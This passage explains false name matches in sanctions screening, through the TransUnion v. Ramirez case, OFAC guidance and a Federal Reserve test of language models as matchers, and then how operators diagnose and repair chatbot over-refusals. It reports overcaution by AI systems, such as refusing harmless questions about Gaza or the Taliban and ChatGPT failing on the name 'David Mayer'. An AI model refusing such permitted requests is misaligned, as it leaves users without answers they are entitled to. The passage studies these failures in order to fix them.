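These counts support part of the invented example, since some names appear on the lists far more often than others. They also show that the group most exposed to false matches can change with foreign policy. Castellum.AI used public name databases to classify names as Muslim or Slavic, and some people fit both categories, such as the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, who has a Muslim first name and a Slavic-style surname.

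However, counting the names on the lists doesn't measure the false match rate. Alexander is common on the lists, but a bank that also requires the surname to match will clear most Alexanders automatically. The rate also depends on the bank's customers. Slavic names on the lists will cause more false matches at a bank in Warsaw than at one in Karachi.

### The missing rates by ethnicity and nationality

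No bank, regulator or vendor appears to have published false match rates in sanctions screening broken down by ethnicity or nationality, so the 3 and 0.2 per cent in the example cannot be compared with measured rates. One reason is that firms keep their screening data private. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) describes sanctions data used for matching as typically proprietary or restricted.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of name matching. In a 2021 statement on background checks, the director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that matching by name alone was likely to produce more errors for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because their surnames are less varied than those of non-Hispanic white people. The statement accompanied an advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), which the CFPB withdrew in May 2025.

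*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) matched graduates to scientific publications by name. Only about 6 per cent of the matches for East Asian names were correct, while matches for African and Italian names were relatively accurate. Errors can therefore depend strongly on a name's origin, but the figure is the share of matches that were correct, not the share of people who were wrongly matched.

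A group can have more accurate alerts than everyone else and still receive most of the false ones. In the invented example, this would happen if all 9 listed people caught had names common on the list. One alert in 334 would then be correct for people with such names, and none would be correct for everyone else.

Outsiders could estimate the missing rates by running synthetic customers through screening software, as Huyut did. Each name would need to appear as often as it does among real customers. Huyut deliberately included many people who shared a listed person's name, so the alert rates in that test don't apply to a bank.

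### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. The dealership ran a credit check, and the salesman told Ramirez that he was on "a terrorist list". The credit report came from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the report listed his name as a match for two people on the OFAC list, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera.

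The same report showed that this was wrong, because it gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and the listed men were born in 1951 and the 1960s. The salesman refused to check further, and Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, its staff repeatedly said that his report contained no alert. The company then sent him a copy of the report without the alert, followed by a separate letter that said he was a potential match but didn't explain how to dispute this. Ramirez cancelled a family holiday abroad and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company.

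TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002. Its supplier, Accuity, compared only first and last names and accepted similar spellings, such as Cortez and Cortes. For other information, such as tax debts, TransUnion also checked at least one more detail, like a birth date or an address. It skipped this check for the alerts because it thought they were exempt from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, since Accuity stored the data. The Act requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy".

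TransUnion had already lost a case over a false alert. Sandra Cortez sued the company in 2005 after an alert delayed her purchase of a car for hours. A jury awarded her $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000. In August 2010 an appeals court upheld the verdict and noted that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. OFAC warned the company in a letter that October that alerts without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent people.

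TransUnion changed "match" to "potential match" and began to require exact first and last names. The Ninth Circuit says this cut the false-positive rate from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. That rate is presumably the share of people wrongly flagged. It can't be the share of alerts that were false, because TransUnion could not show that a single alert had ever been right. Even the lower rate would mean 5,000 people wrongly flagged in every million.

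Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. All of them had asked for a copy of their credit report between January and July 2011 and received the confusing letter. Many others probably had a false alert but never asked for their report. During those seven months, TransUnion sent potential lenders the reports of 1,853 people in the group.

A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the law by failing to take reasonable steps to make the alerts accurate, leaving them out of the copies it sent to consumers, and failing to include a summary of consumers' rights with the letters. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit considered the punitive damages excessive and reduced them to $3,936.88 each, lowering the total to about $40 million.

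On 25 June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment, five to four. It held that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to lenders could sue over the inaccurate alerts, but the other 6,332 could not, because alerts that stayed in TransUnion's own files had not concretely harmed them. Only Ramirez could sue over the information missing from the letters, because nobody else had shown that they had opened theirs.

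Justice Clarence Thomas and the three liberal justices dissented. Thomas wrote that TransUnion's misconduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, did not defend the alerts. He noted that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some* (2021).

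The parties then settled for $9 million, and a judge gave final approval in December 2022. Troutman Pepper, a law firm that reported on the settlement, says the plaintiffs' lawyers expected people with valid claims to receive more than $2,000 each. Members of the original group could still claim if they proved that TransUnion had sent their report to a third party. The judge also approved $4.2 million in legal fees and $75,000 for Ramirez.

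### Muslim customers and stopped payments

Sinnar collected several cases of Muslims, and people with names common among Muslims, who had trouble with ordinary purchases. Tom Kubbany, who was born in Michigan, was trying to get a mortgage when he learned that his credit report linked him to a son of Saddam Hussein. The sanctions list gave Kubbany's middle name, Hassan, as an alias of the son, who was 30 years younger than Kubbany. A Western Union agent near Sacramento withheld $50 for three days from a customer whose first and middle names were Mohammed Ali. An employee explained that the customer "had a Muslim name".

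A couple in Roseville, California, tried to buy a treadmill on credit, and the bank's representative told them to wait 72 hours because the husband's first name was Hussein. PayPal blocked the account of Muslim Advocates, a civil rights group, over the name of its treasurer, M. Yusuf Mohamed, and the group couldn't receive online donations until he sent identity documents. Neither man's full name was on the sanctions list, but software or staff had reacted to part of it.

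The cases date from 2007 or earlier, and a civil rights organisation chose them, so they can't show how often this happens or whether it still does. But they show that the threshold is only part of the problem. The bank's representative said the extra checks were "because of Saddam Hussein", which suggests that a person drew the connection, whatever the software had flagged. Sinnar also describes a couple in Phoenix who could not complete the purchase of their first home because the husband's common Latino name matched a list entry. The entry gave no birth date or birthplace, so the company handling the sale could not compare those details with his.

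Banks and payment companies may also check the message that accompanies a payment. OpenSanctions reports that vague matches such as "ISIS" often raise alerts, and Isis is also a woman's first name. The word "Persian" in a payment for a rug, or "Palestine" in a donation, could also raise a false alert. Nobody appears to have published reliable figures on how often such words stop a payment.

### Why penalties favour over-flagging

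A US business can face a civil penalty for dealing with a listed person even if it didn't know who the customer was. Sinnar notes that the main American order against terrorist financing made no exception for small transactions. *OpenSanctions Pairs* puts fines for noncompliance in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Regulators also criticise weak software. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on OFAC's enforcement, notes that the agency counted "weak algorithms" against the payment company Payoneer when it assessed a violation. MoneyGram, another payment company, processed transactions for blocked people in federal prisons, partly because its name matching failed. OFAC doesn't recommend a match threshold, so a firm that misses a blocked person has to defend the one it chose.

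Suppose it costs a bank $20 to check an alert, and dealing with a listed person costs it an average of $1 million in penalties. The bank saves money by checking any match with a better than 1 in 50,000 chance of being right. In the earlier example, one alert in 530 was right, so this bank might well lower its threshold and flag even more people.

The calculation leaves out the cost to the customer. If the bank also counted $100 for the customer's lost time, the break-even point would move to about 1 in 8,300, and it would still make sense to quickly compare birth dates for thousands of innocent people to catch one listed person. The calculation doesn't justify turning somebody away without that check, because losing a home or a job costs that person far more than $100.

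Refusal can still be the cheapest choice for a business. A car dealer who turns away a flagged customer loses the profit on one sale, but one who mistakenly sells to a sanctioned person risks a fine. The salesman who refused to investigate Ramirez's alert avoided that risk, although the birth years on the report would have shown in seconds that Ramirez was not the person on the list.

Companies can owe damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for some false matches, as TransUnion did. But after the Supreme Court's ruling, people generally can't recover damages in federal court for a false alert that nobody outside the company has seen. It is also hard for people to sue over an alert they don't know about, and a landlord or employer can easily give another reason for rejecting them. In 2007 the Treasury had no procedure for people whom businesses repeatedly confused with somebody on the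 list. Sinnar points out that they might have to prove their identity again at every bank and car dealership.

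## Reducing false matches without missing listed people

A bank can reduce false matches by flagging fewer customers, but it may then miss somebody who is on the list. Bank of Scotland missed a listed person in February 2023. The customer, who was under British sanctions against Russia, opened an account with a UK passport that spelled the name slightly differently from the sanctions list. The first name had one changed letter and one extra letter, the surname had one changed letter, and the middle name was missing. The bank's software raised no sanctions alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383. The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation fined the bank £160,000, according to its *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026).

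A screening team therefore needs to know how each repair affects both kinds of error. The table continues the invented example of a bank with a million customers, and each row adds one repair to those above it. Only ten of these customers are listed, too few to show small changes, so the last column gives the number missed per 100 listed people. The last two rows describe a repeat screening of the same customers.

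| Repair added | False matches, names common on the lists | False matches, other names | Total false matches | Listed people missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (name software only) | 3,000 | 1,800 | 4,800 | 10 |
| Compare birth dates and countries | 600 | 180 | 780 | 12 |
| Ignore vague aliases | 500 | 160 | 660 | 13 |
| Allow for how common a name is | 250 | 200 | 450 | 11 |
| Skip customers already cleared | 25 | 20 | 45 | 11 |
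| Add a language model | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

### Birth dates and countries

A full date of birth can rule out nearly everybody who shares a listed person's name. Suppose 500 customers share the name. Adults' birth dates are spread over roughly 55 years, or 20,000 days, so there is about a 1 in 40 chance that at least one of the 500 has the same birth date as the listed person. If the list gives only a year, about nine of them will match. Birth dates are less useful for people from places with poor birth records, because their documents often show 1 January.

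In September 2026 OFAC rewrote its guidance on judging a match. OFAC suggests checking whether the customer's birth date, identification number or nationality differs from the listed person's, and says that firms may need to ask for documents such as a birth certificate. If a firm can reasonably determine that the match is wrong, it may go ahead with the transaction. The old guidance generally ruled out a match if only one of two or more names agreed, such as the surname. The new guidance treats this as one consideration among several, so a cautious bank may now spend longer on such a customer.

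Nationality is weaker evidence than a birth date. The listed person Bank of Scotland missed was a British citizen, so a bank that assumed everyone on the Russia list was Russian would have made the same mistake. A shared nationality also proves little. A customer and a listed person with the same Persian name may well both be Iranian, so a scoring system that adds many points for a shared nationality will flag Iranians unnecessarily.

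In the example, checking birth dates and countries removes 84 per cent of all false matches. It removes 90 per cent for most names but only 80 per cent for names that are common on the lists, because a customer with a common name may match several entries and the software has to rule out every one. The share of customers with common names who are wrongly flagged falls from 3 to 0.6 per cent, but they go from 15 times as likely as other customers to be wrongly flagged to 30 times. The bank also misses two more listed people per 100, for instance because the list gives the wrong birth date.

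None of this works if the list entry has no birth date, which is a problem mainly with older entries. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* describes a July 2026 attempt to fix this. OFAC improved the identifying information in 22 entries and resolved 18 sets of duplicates. It also removed 84 people and entities, some of whose entries had too little information for effective screening. Better entries help every bank at once and make listed people easier to find, but 22 is a small share of a list with thousands of names.

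### Aliases that are too vague

Sanctions lists include nicknames that could apply to thousands of people. OFAC calls these "weak" aliases. According to OFAC's *Weak Aliases*, a computer program checked every alias on its main list for five features:

- The alias is short.
- It contains digits.
- It contains common words that form a nickname, as in "Ahmed the Tall".
- It refers to a place, as in "Ahmed the Sudanese".
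- It has only two words, one of which is a very common prefix, as in "Mr. Smith".

An alias with any of these features went to a specialist, who decided whether to label it weak. None of the five features measures how many people have the name, so a long alias of two very common names could go unlabeled.

OFAC doesn't generally expect firms to screen for weak aliases. Its 2026 guidance confirms that a firm may set its software to ignore them as part of a risk-based decision. Analysts can still use a weak alias to check an alert that something else raised. For example, if a customer's full name and birth year match a list entry, knowing that people also call the customer "Ahmed the Tall" helps the analyst assess the match.

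A firm that ignores weak aliases can still break the law by letting a payment reach a listed person. But OFAC says it generally won't impose a civil penalty if the weak alias was the only sign of a sanctions link, the firm had no other reason to know about it, and the firm has a rigorous compliance programme.

In the example, ignoring weak aliases removes another 120 false matches and misses one more of every 100 listed people. This works only if the software reads the label that marks an alias as weak. OFAC puts weak aliases in quotation marks in the text version of its list and marks them with a "LowQuality" field in its most detailed format. A team should check that its supplier hasn't dropped that field.

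### Common names and rare names

A single threshold treats a name shared by 2,000 customers the same as a name only one customer has. If one of the 2,000 is the listed person, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being that person before anybody checks a birth date. An equally close match on a rare name is much more likely to be right.

A bank can allow for this by counting how many of its customers have each name. It should count different spellings together, because Mohammed, Muhammad and Mohamed would each look rarer than the name is if counted separately. For common names, it can then accept the same range of spellings but require a second matching detail, such as the birth year, before raising an alert. If a payment order gives only a name, somebody still has to look for that detail. Requiring a second detail is safer than raising the threshold for common names, because Huyut's screening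 program already missed nearly a third of the listed people whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, and a higher threshold would miss more.

Banks can also add known spellings to the sanctions list instead of lowering the match threshold for everyone. Bank of Scotland's parent company, Lloyds Banking Group, already had the right spelling in a commercial list of politically exposed persons, such as politicians and senior officials. A check against that list raised an alert the day after the customer opened the account, but nobody began a review until 13 days later. The reviewer found the sanctions but wrongly concluded that the UK had lifted them, and another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it. Using the same spelling in the sanctions check could have caught the customer at the start, without flagging everyone with a similar name.

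OFSI expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions to supplement the official list with relevant information, but it doesn't require firms to buy commercial lists. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) also advises firms to check how well their software handles different transliterations, and to make sure front-line staff know whom to contact about a possible match.

In the example, requiring a second detail halves the false matches for common names but makes the bank miss two more listed people per 100. The bank then adds known spellings and lowers its threshold for rare names, which produces 40 more false matches but finds four more listed people per 100. Together, these changes reduce both false matches and missed listed people.

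### Lists of cleared customers

Banks screen the same customers repeatedly, so an innocent customer may trigger the same alert every time. To prevent this, many banks keep a list of customers an analyst has cleared, and the software suppresses their alerts. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance* calls this a common and legitimate practice but warns that firms need to review the list.

OFAC issued that guidance on 21 October 2015, the same day it published a case that showed why it was needed. *Enforcement Information for October 21, 2015* (2015) describes a carpet company, a customer of Marshall and Ilsley Bank in the United States, that repeatedly triggered alerts because its name included the word "Persian". The bank added the company to its cleared list in May 2009, when US law allowed imports of Iranian carpets under a general licence, a permission that applies to anyone who meets its conditions.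 OFAC revoked the licence in September 2010, but the company stayed on the cleared list.

In February 2011 the company sent a payment for carpets it had bought from an Iranian business. Another bank stopped the transfer and asked for more information. An employee at Marshall and Ilsley learned what the payment was for but didn't tell the compliance department, and the bank processed five more transfers. The six payments totaled $67,357. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation against BMO Harris, which had taken over the bank's business, but did not fine it.

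The word "Persian" was poor evidence, but this company was buying from Iran, which was legal in 2009. The bank called the alert a false hit, which hid the reason for clearing it. If it had recorded "carpet imports, allowed under the general licence", someone could have searched the records for that licence when OFAC revoked it. OFAC published the case as an example of a failure, so it doesn't show that companies with "Persian" in their names are generally risky.

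A bank can also clear a customer on weak evidence. BankersOnline's *Banco do Brasil, S.A. settles OFAC liability* (2015) reports that the bank's New York branch put the company Isfahan Internacional Importadora on its "Good Guy" list, although Isfahan is a city in Iran. The branch relied on what the company had told the bank's affiliate in Brazil. The bank paid $139,500 to settle seven apparent violations of the Iran sanctions.

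OFAC suggests four safeguards. Compliance staff should oversee the list of cleared customers and review it periodically. The software shouldn't automatically suppress an alert when a new or changed sanctions entry resembles a cleared customer. The bank should update the list when sanctions rules change, and recheck a customer when details such as its owner, address or type of business change.

In the example, 405 of the 450 wrongly flagged customers raise no alert at the next screening. The bank rechecks the other 45 because their details or the sanctions entries have changed. Skipping those checks would eliminate repeat alerts, but the bank could then miss a customer whom the government had since listed.

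### The Federal Reserve experiment

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether language models could judge matches better than the usual scoring methods. Both work at the US Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives their own views.

The researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. The entries came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the UK and the US. Each name or address appeared in four pairs, making 2,756 pairs in all. Two were easy, with either identical or unrelated text. The other two were a close match and a close non-match, which GPT-4o wrote and people reviewed. For "Havin Bank Limited", the close match was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the close non-match was "Haven Banking Co."

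Allen and Hatfield tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four developers:

| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout 17B |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large | Mistral Small |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | Nova Micro |

The prompt gave a few examples and asked for a score from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The researchers compared the results with four common "fuzzy" methods, which compare spelling: edit distance, Jaro–Winkler and two versions of edit distance that allow for words in a different order. To make the comparison harder for the language models, they also standardised abbreviations, such as "Ltd" and "St.", and added a fifth method, the weighted ratio. This method chooses among several scores depending on the length of the text.

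The weighted ratio was the best fuzzy method overall. Averaged over thresholds between 80 and 95, the larger language models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and found 11 per cent more true matches. For example, if the weighted ratio found 85 of 100 true matches, the larger models would find about 94. The smaller models also found 11 per cent more matches, with 80 per cent fewer false positives. When abbreviations were not standardised, the larger models found 40 per cent more matches than the average of the four basic methods, so much of that advantage came from recognising abbreviations that a simple program can handle.

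Raising the threshold barely affected the language models, because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100. The fuzzy methods produced fewer false positives at a higher threshold but missed many more true matches.

The language models were far slower than the fuzzy methods, which took about 7 milliseconds for 400 comparisons. The larger models averaged 180 seconds and the smaller ones 135 seconds. At the larger models' speed, comparing a million customers with 10,000 listed names one pair at a time would take about 140 years, while checking only the 4,809 alerts from the invented bank's first screening would take 36 minutes.

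Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using a language model only for uncertain cases. Their system accepts exact matches immediately and calculates the weighted ratio for the rest. It rejects pairs that score below 45, accepts those above 98 and sends the others to the language model. This cut the larger models' average time to 99 seconds, and the fastest one's to 49, with almost no change in accuracy. But the researchers chose the two limits by looking at the test results, so a bank would need to check them on new data.

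The 92 per cent figure may not hold in a real bank. Half of the test pairs were true matches, but in the invented example only about one in 530 alerts is correct. The test also counted an alert on "Haven Banking Co." as a false positive, although a bank might well want to check a name so close to the sanctioned "Havin Bank Limited".

### What the test leaves out about personal names

The experiment can't show whether people from different naming traditions would benefit equally, because it included no personal names. Allen and Hatfield left them out because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations, which were beyond the scope of the study. They warn that standardising text is less reliable for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common original languages on those lists. Language models might help more with these names, since the usual methods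 handle them badly, or they might also make more mistakes with them.

A model that compares only names also can't tell apart two people with the same name, which limits how much it can help people with common names. However well it handles Spanish spelling, it couldn't have distinguished Sergio Ramirez from a listed namesake without their birth dates.

In the example, the language model clears 90 per cent of the remaining false matches for most names and 60 per cent for names common on the lists. Total false matches fall from 45 to 12, but customers with common names become 45 times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, up from 11 times. The model also wrongly clears one more listed person per 100. A bank that measured only total false matches would see the improvement but miss both of these problems.

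### Testing a matcher for associations with nationality

Language models contain information that can help with matching. Allen and Hatfield mention the street layouts of major cities and the abbreviations for types of company. But a model may also have learned from news reports to associate Syrian names with terrorism, and so give a Syrian customer a higher match score than the names justify. The researchers didn't test for this, and an analyst who receives only the score couldn't tell whether it had happened.

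A bank can test whether a customer's nationality alone changes the match score. It takes 1,000 pairs of customers and listed people who are known to be different, using only sanctions entries that give no nationality. It scores each pair twice, changing only the customer's nationality from Portuguese to Syrian. The score shouldn't change, because with no nationality in the sanctions entry, the customer's nationality doesn't help show whether the two people are the same.

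Suppose the model flags 20 of the pairs when the customer is Portuguese and 40 when the customer is Syrian. It flags only the Syrian version in 25 pairs and only the Portuguese version in 5. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.9 to 3.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The bank could remove nationality from the prompt, but the model may still infer it from the name.

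Testing the names themselves is harder, because changing one letter can produce a different name, as with Hamid and Hamad. People who know each language should first decide which pairs are spellings of the same name. Each language group should include listed people with realistic spelling variations. The bank can then run the language model and its existing software on the same pairs, and count false matches and missed matches separately for Arabic, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and other names. Separate counts would show, for example, if the language model halves false matches for Spanish names but not for Arabic ones.

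If the test finds a bias, raising the threshold from 85 to 95 won't correct many results when most scores are near 0 or 100, as they were in the Federal Reserve experiment.

### Explanations and records

A reviewer can't tell from a score of 12 out of 100 why a bank cleared an alert. OFAC now says that organisations should keep complete and accurate records of how they investigated a possible match and what information they relied on, and it may ask to see them. It would be useful for the bank to record, for example, that the customer was born in 1976 and everyone on the matching entries was born before 1970. If a language model contributed, the bank should also save the prompt, the model version and the score.

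OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) sets a ten-year retention period for records of transactions covered by its regulations. It lists testing and auditing among the essential parts of a compliance programme, but leaves firms to design one that suits their size, customers and products. Vixio's *EBA Unveils Final Guidelines To Strengthen EU Sanctions Compliance* reports that the European Banking Authority requires payment and crypto companies to test their screening tools regularly, including their settings and how quickly and accurately they process alerts.

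These texts don't ban language models, but OpenSanctions prefers to start with traditional methods because financial institutions must be able to explain and audit what their systems do. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't fully solve this, since the reasons it gives may not reflect what produced the score. A bank could use the model to decide which alerts analysts check first, but require a conflicting birth date or another verifiable detail before anyone closes an alert.

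OFAC no longer confirms whether a possible match is right, so the bank has to decide. If a business mistakes someone for a listed person, OFAC advises them to send the business a screenshot from the sanctions search tool and an official identity document that shows the differences. If a bank has already frozen their money, they can apply to OFAC for a licence to release it.

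## Finding the cause and correcting models and filters

When a chatbot refuses a question about Gaza, the user can't see whether a block list, a classifier or the language model caused the refusal, whereas a bank analyst can see which list entry raised an alert. The chatbot's operator can usually find the cause in its own logs, and it needs to, because each component requires a different fix.

### Which component refused

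Each request should have an identifier, and every component should record its decision under it. A block list should record the entry that matched and whether the match blocked the text or only flagged it. A classifier should record its score, threshold and version. For the language model, the log should include the version, the system prompt, and the reply before any filter replaced it. Many systems stop at the first component that blocks a request, which leaves no record of what the others would have done. It's better to run the remaining components on a copy of the request and log their decisions too.

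If the log is incomplete, staff can replay the request in a closed test environment without the outer filters. They should use only requests that annotators have labelled harmless, and send each one several times because replies vary. They should also send the matched version, which has an ordinary place name instead. If the model refuses that too, the conflict-linked term probably isn't the cause.

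| What the log or the replay shows | Where to look |
|---|---|
| A list entry matched and blocked the text | Block list |
| No entry matched, but a classifier's score was above the threshold | Classifier |
| No filter acted, and the model refuses only with the operator's system prompt | System prompt |
| No filter acted, and the model refuses with or without the system prompt | Refusal training |
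| The model wrote an answer, but the user got an error or an apology | Filter on replies |

Several components may block the same request. Suppose a block list stopped 100 harmless requests about Gaza last month. When staff replay them without the list, the classifier blocks 30 and the model refuses another 20. Deleting the list entry would let 50 requests through, and the other 50 would still be refused. An operator who didn't know this might conclude the deletion had failed and put the entry back.

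If the model itself refuses, staff can try to find the word that caused it. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, give the example of a model that wouldn't explain the history of the Taliban because of the group's name. Their benchmark, XSB, has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and people marked the words likely to cause a refusal. The simplest of their three methods masks one word at a time and measures how the output changes. It agreed with the human labels 71 per cent of the time. The best method, SHAP, estimates a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words, and agreed 82 per cent of the time. Either is good enough to suggest a cause, which staff can then check with matched prompts. A written reasoning trace, like the one in which DeepSeek-R1 called the Falun Gong a sensitive group, can provide another clue.

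### The name "David Mayer"

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed whenever a conversation included the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the chatbot showed an error message and ended the chat. Language models usually refuse in words, so the error suggested that a filter outside the model was responsible. The error didn't show why the filter blocked that name.

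The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester whose name a Chechen militant on a terrorist watch list had once used as an alias. Mayer's family said the confusion had disrupted his travel, frozen his payments and blocked his academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. Anyone who knew that security lists often catch the wrong person could very plausibly have concluded that ChatGPT wouldn't say his name because it had copied such a list.

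The other blocked names don't fit that theory. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action against OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had been arrested for bribery. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. He told 404 Media that he hadn't filed a lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the legal "right to be forgotten", said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him. The fifth name was David Faber, a television news anchor.

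Some people online thought the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, but they had no evidence. Another theory was that ChatGPT failed on Turley's and Zittrain's names because the New York Times had cited their work in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. 404 Media tested this by entering the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT handled them normally. The test ruled out the idea that ChatGPT failed on the name of every writer cited in the lawsuit, but it couldn't show the real reason for the failures.

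OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, and it fixed the error. It wouldn't say whether the professor's troubles were related. It also didn't explain which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, who or what had added the name, or why the other four names still caused errors after the fix. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a privacy request was connected to the militant's alias.

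The New York Times also asked ChatGPT what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure and that it could normally mention any name. A language model has no record of what a separate filter did unless somebody gives it one, so its answer is no better than an outsider's guess. An employee could have quickly found the reason in a list that recorded why each name was added to the filter.

### Repairing a block list

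The first repair is to replace name fragments with full names and their known spellings. Instagram's mistake with #AlAqsa would not have happened if the entry had included "Martyrs Brigade". But "David Mayer" is already a full name, so the filter also has to check context. Instead of blocking a match immediately, it can send the text to a second check of how the name is used. For a payment, that check should compare birth dates. A chatbot only answering a question about somebody rarely needs to block the name at all.

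Every entry also needs an owner, a reason, a source and an expiry date. The owner answers questions about the entry, such as why the filter blocks the name "David Mayer". The reason shows what would make the entry obsolete, such as the end of a court case or the removal of a group from a sanctions list. When an entry expires, the system should send the owner a renewal request. Legally required entries should stay active until someone reviews them, while the others can switch from blocking text to only logging it.

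An operator can estimate the effect of an entry before adding it by running it on old messages. In an invented example, "Aqsa" matches 5,000 messages from the past month. Staff read a random 200 and find that 4 concern the Brigades, which suggests about 100 in all. The full name, with its known spellings, matches 80 messages. It misses about 20 that use a shorter name, but it also does not match some 4,900 messages about the mosque and other subjects. Of the 80 matches, 76 are news reports or questions that the policy allows. Blocking every match would still be wrong 95 per cent of the time, so these messages should go to the second check.

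No published study appears to measure how much such repairs reduce false refusals or how much harm they let through, so the operator has to measure both effects, as in the example.

### Retraining a classifier

If "Gaza" appears mostly in abusive comments in a classifier's training data, the classifier needs more harmless examples containing the word. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In its training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but 0.5 per cent of all comments, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers added harmless passages containing the worst-affected terms until texts containing each term were toxic about as often as comments in general.

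The same calculation works for a place name. If "Gaza" appears in 60 toxic and 40 harmless comments, and 10 per cent of all comments are toxic, the operator has to add 500 harmless examples to bring the toxic share of comments mentioning Gaza down to 10 per cent. Dixon and colleagues also matched the lengths of the passages, because toxic comments tend to be short. Otherwise the classifier might learn that long texts about Gaza are harmless and still block short ones.

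Researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to 127,820 comments, then measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on test sentences about many different groups and barely changed on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages lowered both figures slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. The improvement was small, though, and people don't write about their home town the way encyclopedias do. An operator would do better to collect harmless posts in the dialects its users write in.

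The AUC can also hide the problem when it is calculated separately for each group of comments. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave higher scores to every comment containing the word "short", toxic or not. The AUC was a high 0.93 within each group, because the toxic comments still scored above the harmless ones, but only 0.79 when all the groups were combined. A platform that blocked everything above one threshold would remove many more harmless comments about short people than about tall ones.

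The operator therefore has to compare error rates at the threshold it actually uses. Dixon and colleagues add up how far each term's false positive rate is from the overall rate, and do the same for false negatives:

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall rate − rate for that term|

If the rates are 6 per cent for Gaza, 4 for Syria and 1 each for Lisbon and Amman, and each has the same number of harmless texts, the overall rate is 3 per cent. The differences from the overall rate are 3, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 8 points. This sum is convenient for comparing two versions of a classifier on the same terms. But it grows with the number of terms and doesn't show which term has the highest rate, so the operator should also look at the separate rates.

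Changing the threshold is quicker than retraining but usually lets more harmful text through. For example, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 might lower the false positive rate for Gaza from 6 to 2 per cent but raise the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses from 10 to 25 per cent. The operator could use the higher threshold only for texts that mention Gaza, but then the extra missed texts would all mention Gaza, and some would be threats against people who live there.

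Another option is to send uncertain cases to human reviewers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models and specialised safety classifiers on the same set of about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Leaving the least certain cases to people lowered every model's error rate on the rest, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85 per cent of the harmless texts, and its confidence on them was far higher than its accuracy, so reviewers who see only its uncertain decisions would miss many of its mistakes.

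A newer approach builds the balance into the training data from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for requests to chatbots. Its training data divides harmful requests into narrow subcategories and includes harmless counterparts with the same subject and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. It also contains both harmful and harmless requests in each of 46 languages, so that the classifier wouldn't treat a language as a warning sign. On seven test sets, the smaller version of the classifier wrongly flagged an average of 4.3 per cent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 per cent of harmful ones. It had the best average score of the downloadable classifiers compared. Those classifiers differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the matched requests contributed. The rate of wrongly flagged prompts about Gaza could also be much higher than the average.

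### Training a model on harmless look-alikes

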